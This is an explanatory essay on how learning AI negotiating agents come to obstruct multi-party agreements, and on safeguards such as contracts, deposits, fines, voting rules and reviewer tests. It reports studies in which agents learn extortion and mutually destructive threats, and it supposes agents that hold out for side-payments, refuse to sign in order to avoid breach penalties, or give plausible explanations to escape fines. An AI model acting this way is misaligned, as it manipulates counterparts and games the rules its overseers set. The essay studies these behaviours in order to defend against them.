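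The agent began by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. Once the naive learner was cooperating often enough, the agent alternated between plain defection and extortion, under which cooperation was still the learner's best reply. The agent lost an average of 0.51 per round, half of what it would have lost under mutual cooperation. The naive learner lost 2.14, although it could have limited its loss to 2 by always defecting. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that all the shaping methods it tested reached policies resembling extortion in longer versions of the game.

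Language models can also learn to shape their opponents. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small model to play against each other. When both were naive learners, they learned to defect and scored 1 each. When one learned to shape the other, it scored 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. The same method produced cooperation when the payoffs favoured it. In a game where two hunters do best if both go after a stag, naive learners averaged 1.30 each, and replacing one with a shaper raised both players' averages to 3.96. The players could only choose between two actions and couldn't talk, so the results may not carry over to negotiations in ordinary language.

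These experiments suggest that a party that bases its side-payments on whatever ended the last dispute can teach its counterpart to start the next one. Parties facing a blocker could protect themselves by setting their payment policy before the talks and not letting their own agents revise it in response to refusals. As with human blockers, the drawback is that a rigid policy also denies more to a party that really needs it.

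Payment can have the opposite effect if it rewards cooperation from the start. In 2020, Yang and colleagues proposed letting each learning agent give rewards to the others. Each agent learns which rewards to offer by estimating how they will change the recipients' behaviour and, in turn, its own results. In the five-party example, such an agent might offer a small bonus for signing on the first day and nothing for signing after a refusal. This is safe as long as the recipient only responds to the rewards offered, but one that has learned to influence its payers could hold out until the bonus grows.

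### Contracts between learners

Learning agents seem to need binding contracts, which remove the need to trust the other side. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) had three agents play a game in which each starts with five chips. On its turn, an agent gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie share a prize of 1. Two agents that exchanged chips would beat the third and get half each. But the one that gives first may get nothing back, so all three learned to throw their chips away, and each got a third.

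The researchers then let agents offer contracts of the form "I will do this if you do that". If two agents made matching offers, the program forced both to comply. Two agents with this ability learned to exchange chips and shut out a third that lacked it. When all three could make contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair.

Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that an agent could break if it accepted a penalty. At first, this made things worse. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break most of the contracts they sign, so they learned that signing leads to penalties and stopped offering contracts before they were able to keep them. The researchers solved this by forcing agents to propose contracts from time to time during training. The agents then learned to form alliances, though they exchanged fewer chips than under unbreakable contracts.

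A penalty for breach could have the same effect in negotiations among AI agents. If the fifth party's agent loses reward whenever it signs an agreement and fails to deliver, the easiest way to avoid the loss is to refuse to sign. Its developer would have accidentally trained a blocker. One precaution is to teach an agent to carry out agreements before teaching it to negotiate them.

Christoffersen and colleagues (2022) studied contracts that transfer reward between agents based on their actions. They proved that when agents can observe everything and the contracts can be detailed enough, equilibrium play maximizes the total reward. This is more optimistic than Jackson and Wilkie's result for two players, who can undo each other's promises with promises of their own. But maximizing the total doesn't determine how the parties divide it. In the chip game, for example, the contracts only moved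 a fixed prize from one player to two others.

### Shutting a learner out

Learning agents may fail to unite against an obstructive party even when they would gain from it. Hughes and colleagues studied a game in which three players each choose one of two actions, and a player whose choice differs from the other two loses. They fixed one player's choice. The other two could have beaten that player by both choosing the opposite action, and each would have received half the prize. Instead, they learned to copy the fixed player and got a third each, because whichever of them switched alone would get nothing. A group that wants its agents to go ahead without a blocker may therefore have to build in the alternative agreement rather than expect the agents to discover it.

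Training can teach an agent to use alternatives that already exist. Liu (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that faced several buyers, and it learned to probe them and close deals with those willing to pay more. The buyer that such an agent drops may be poor rather than obstructive, much as the shut-out player in the chip game had done nothing wrong.

Exclusion also depends on recognizing the excluded party when it returns. Suppose an agent gains 30 more from three successful blocks than it would have from signing at once, and the group then bars it. If the ban lowers its payoff by 10 in each of ten later negotiations, the agent loses far more than it gained. But the ban has no effect if the agent's operator can register the same model under a new name. Under a trust score like Jøsang and Ismail's, the renamed agent would start again at 0.5.

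Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001 for people who trade and talk online under pseudonyms. When a new name is free, a group can protect itself by distrusting every newcomer until they have earned some trust, but this penalises honest newcomers for the misconduct of others. Friedman and Resnick suggested that a trusted body could issue each person a single name that can't be exchanged for another.

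A deposit is another way to make a name valuable. In the example, the agent would have to leave more than 30 with a third party. It would lose the deposit if the group barred it, and get it back after a long enough record of good conduct. An honest party loses only the use of the money while it is held, but a small party may not be able to raise it.

Unlike a human trader, an AI agent can keep its name while its operator replaces the model behind it, so a good record may describe an agent that no longer exists. Records should therefore be attached to the company or person the agent represents, with each change of model noted. This advice is based on experience with human traders and on the arithmetic above. The experiments with learning agents didn't test it, because they gave every player a fixed identity.

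### Punishment and escalating threats

A fine can deter a learner only if it affects what the learner does next. Many deployed models don't change between updates, so a fine reduces the operator's balance without changing the agent's behaviour. For the fine to deter the agent, the operator has to include it in later training or put a record of it where the agent will read it.

If the agent's training does include the fine, the fine has to exceed 7 to make signing the better choice, because blocking earns 7 more than signing in the payoff example. If the others detect only half of all blocking, the fine has to exceed 14. But a fine of 15 could hurt an honest party that refuses a share of 20 because it has an offer of 30 elsewhere. If the others would mistake the party for a blocker, refusing would leave it with 15, so it will sign for 20 and end up 10 worse off than if there were no fine.

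Agents can make this mistake too. In one of Stastny and colleagues' games, an agent punished some of its counterpart's moves as cheating, although the counterpart was only following another defensible idea of fairness. Their more flexible agents avoid this by checking for such a disagreement before they punish.

A learner may also find a way to avoid a fine while still obstructing. If the group fines only unexplained refusals, an agent that refuses with good explanations will earn more than one that signs. The agents that avoided penalties by no longer offering contracts show how easily training can produce such workarounds.

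Threats can do still more damage when both sides make them. Lu and colleagues also tested their agents in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If neither swerves, both lose 100. An older agent, LOLA, accounts for how its opponent will learn from the next move. It quickly learned to go straight, because ordinary learners then swerve, and it earned 0.94 per round against them. When two LOLA agents met, each lost an average of 85.96 per round, equivalent to crashing in about 86% of rounds.

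Each agent's threat worked against opponents that yielded but failed against another agent making the same threat. The agents that Lu and colleagues designed did much better against each other, losing only 0.01 per round in Chicken and learning to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But the researchers had trained these agents together, which rival companies or governments may not do. Before releasing agents that can make threats, developers should at least test them against agents that others have trained.

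The parties could also agree in advance on a milder way to settle a clash. Two drivers who both refuse to swerve might toss a coin to decide who must give way, and negotiators could go to an arbitrator. Both sides would lose less if neither backed down, but they might make threats more often.

### Votes cast by copies of one model

Changing the voting rule doesn't require the agent to learn anything, but it helps less if many voters run on the same model. When ten parties need eight votes and each has a 5% chance of blocking independently, the failure rate is 1.2%. It rises to about 5.2% if four of the parties are copies that always block together, because those four can defeat the agreement alone, and adding more copies to the group would not help.

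Copies of the same model can share a dangerous flaw, such as a habit of refusing first offers or a weakness that an outsider can exploit by sending them all the same message. They won't always vote alike, though, because agents that represent different principals have different payoffs. A group can reduce the risk of shared flaws by using models from several developers. It can also limit each principal to one vote, however many agents that principal runs.

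Computer scientists have studied a related problem, in which some members of a network are faulty and may tell different members different things. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease showed in 1982 that the honest members can agree on a course of action only if the network has at least 3f + 1 members, where f is the number of faulty ones. They called the faulty members traitorous Byzantine generals, so the result is known as the Byzantine bound.

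The problem can't be solved when one of three participants is a traitor. Suppose a chair tells two members how to vote, and they then tell each other what they heard. One heard "yes" from the chair, but the other says he heard "no". The first can't tell whether the chair gave two different instructions or the other member is lying.

With four people, the three members can compare what the chair told each of them. If the chair is honest, at most one of the three reports is false, so the majority is right. If the chair is the traitor, the three members are honest and all see the same three reports, so they reach the same conclusion. By the same bound, a group of ten can cope with three traitors, so four copies with the same serious flaw would put it past its limit. The bound applies when a traitor can alter messages while passing them on, so signatures that nobody can forge remove it.

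Such a protocol stops a blocker from telling one party that it has accepted and another that it has refused. It does nothing about a blocker that openly votes no, because the honest parties all correctly record its refusal. It also doesn't make the terms fair, so four honest agents could follow it perfectly, keep a consistent record, and still agree on terms that rob the fifth party. The bound is a theorem, but applying it to negotiations is an analogy, because the theorem concerns faulty messages and doesn't account for conflicting interests.

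### Who may retrain a blocker?

Unlike a rebel leader, an AI agent can be retrained or replaced overnight by its developer. But the other parties usually have no right to change someone else's agent. That decision belongs to the developer or the principal, the person or organization the agent represents. If blocking earns the principal an extra 7 per negotiation, the principal has no reason to change the agent.

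The parties could agree before the talks to let an independent reviewer order an agent's replacement. The reviewer would have to find out whether the agent was misrepresenting its principal or doing its job. Training can make a faithful agent look more obstructive. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes agents that schedule meetings and negotiate prices or job terms for a principal. Before training, the scheduling agent often accepted the time its counterpart proposed without comparing it with better ones. After training, it turned down times that were possible but bad for its principal. A counterpart who wanted a quick answer might well have complained about the change.

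A reviewer could first ask the principal whether it would accept the terms its agent refused. If the principal says yes, the agent is at fault. If it says no, the agent may have been right to refuse, or the principal may be bluffing.

The reviewer can also test the agent directly, which is much harder to do with a human negotiator. The reviewer could run hundreds of simulated talks in which the agent gets a final offer of 20, with no later rounds. Its no-deal payoff would be 10 in half of the talks and 30 in the other half. A faithful agent should accept in the first case and refuse in the second. An agent that refuses in both has learned to refuse regardless of its principal's interests. If an agent passes this test but refuses 20 in longer talks, it is probably holding out for more.

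The test should include several kinds of counterpart, because an agent that behaves well with familiar ones may not do so with others. Tabacof and Joglekar trained one small model as a seller at a very high learning rate. Its overall score improved, but most of the gain came against a buyer from the same model family as its training partners.

Retraining an agent to agree more often may make it agree to too much. In the study by Bergemann and colleagues, for example, a model began to accept losing deals after reinforcement learning. A reviewer who orders retraining should therefore check afterwards that the agent still refuses offers below its principal's no-deal payoff.

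Replacing the agent will also achieve little if the conditions that produced it remain. If partners still pay four times out of five, a new agent that learns from the same negotiations will again find that blocking earns more than signing (27 versus 20).
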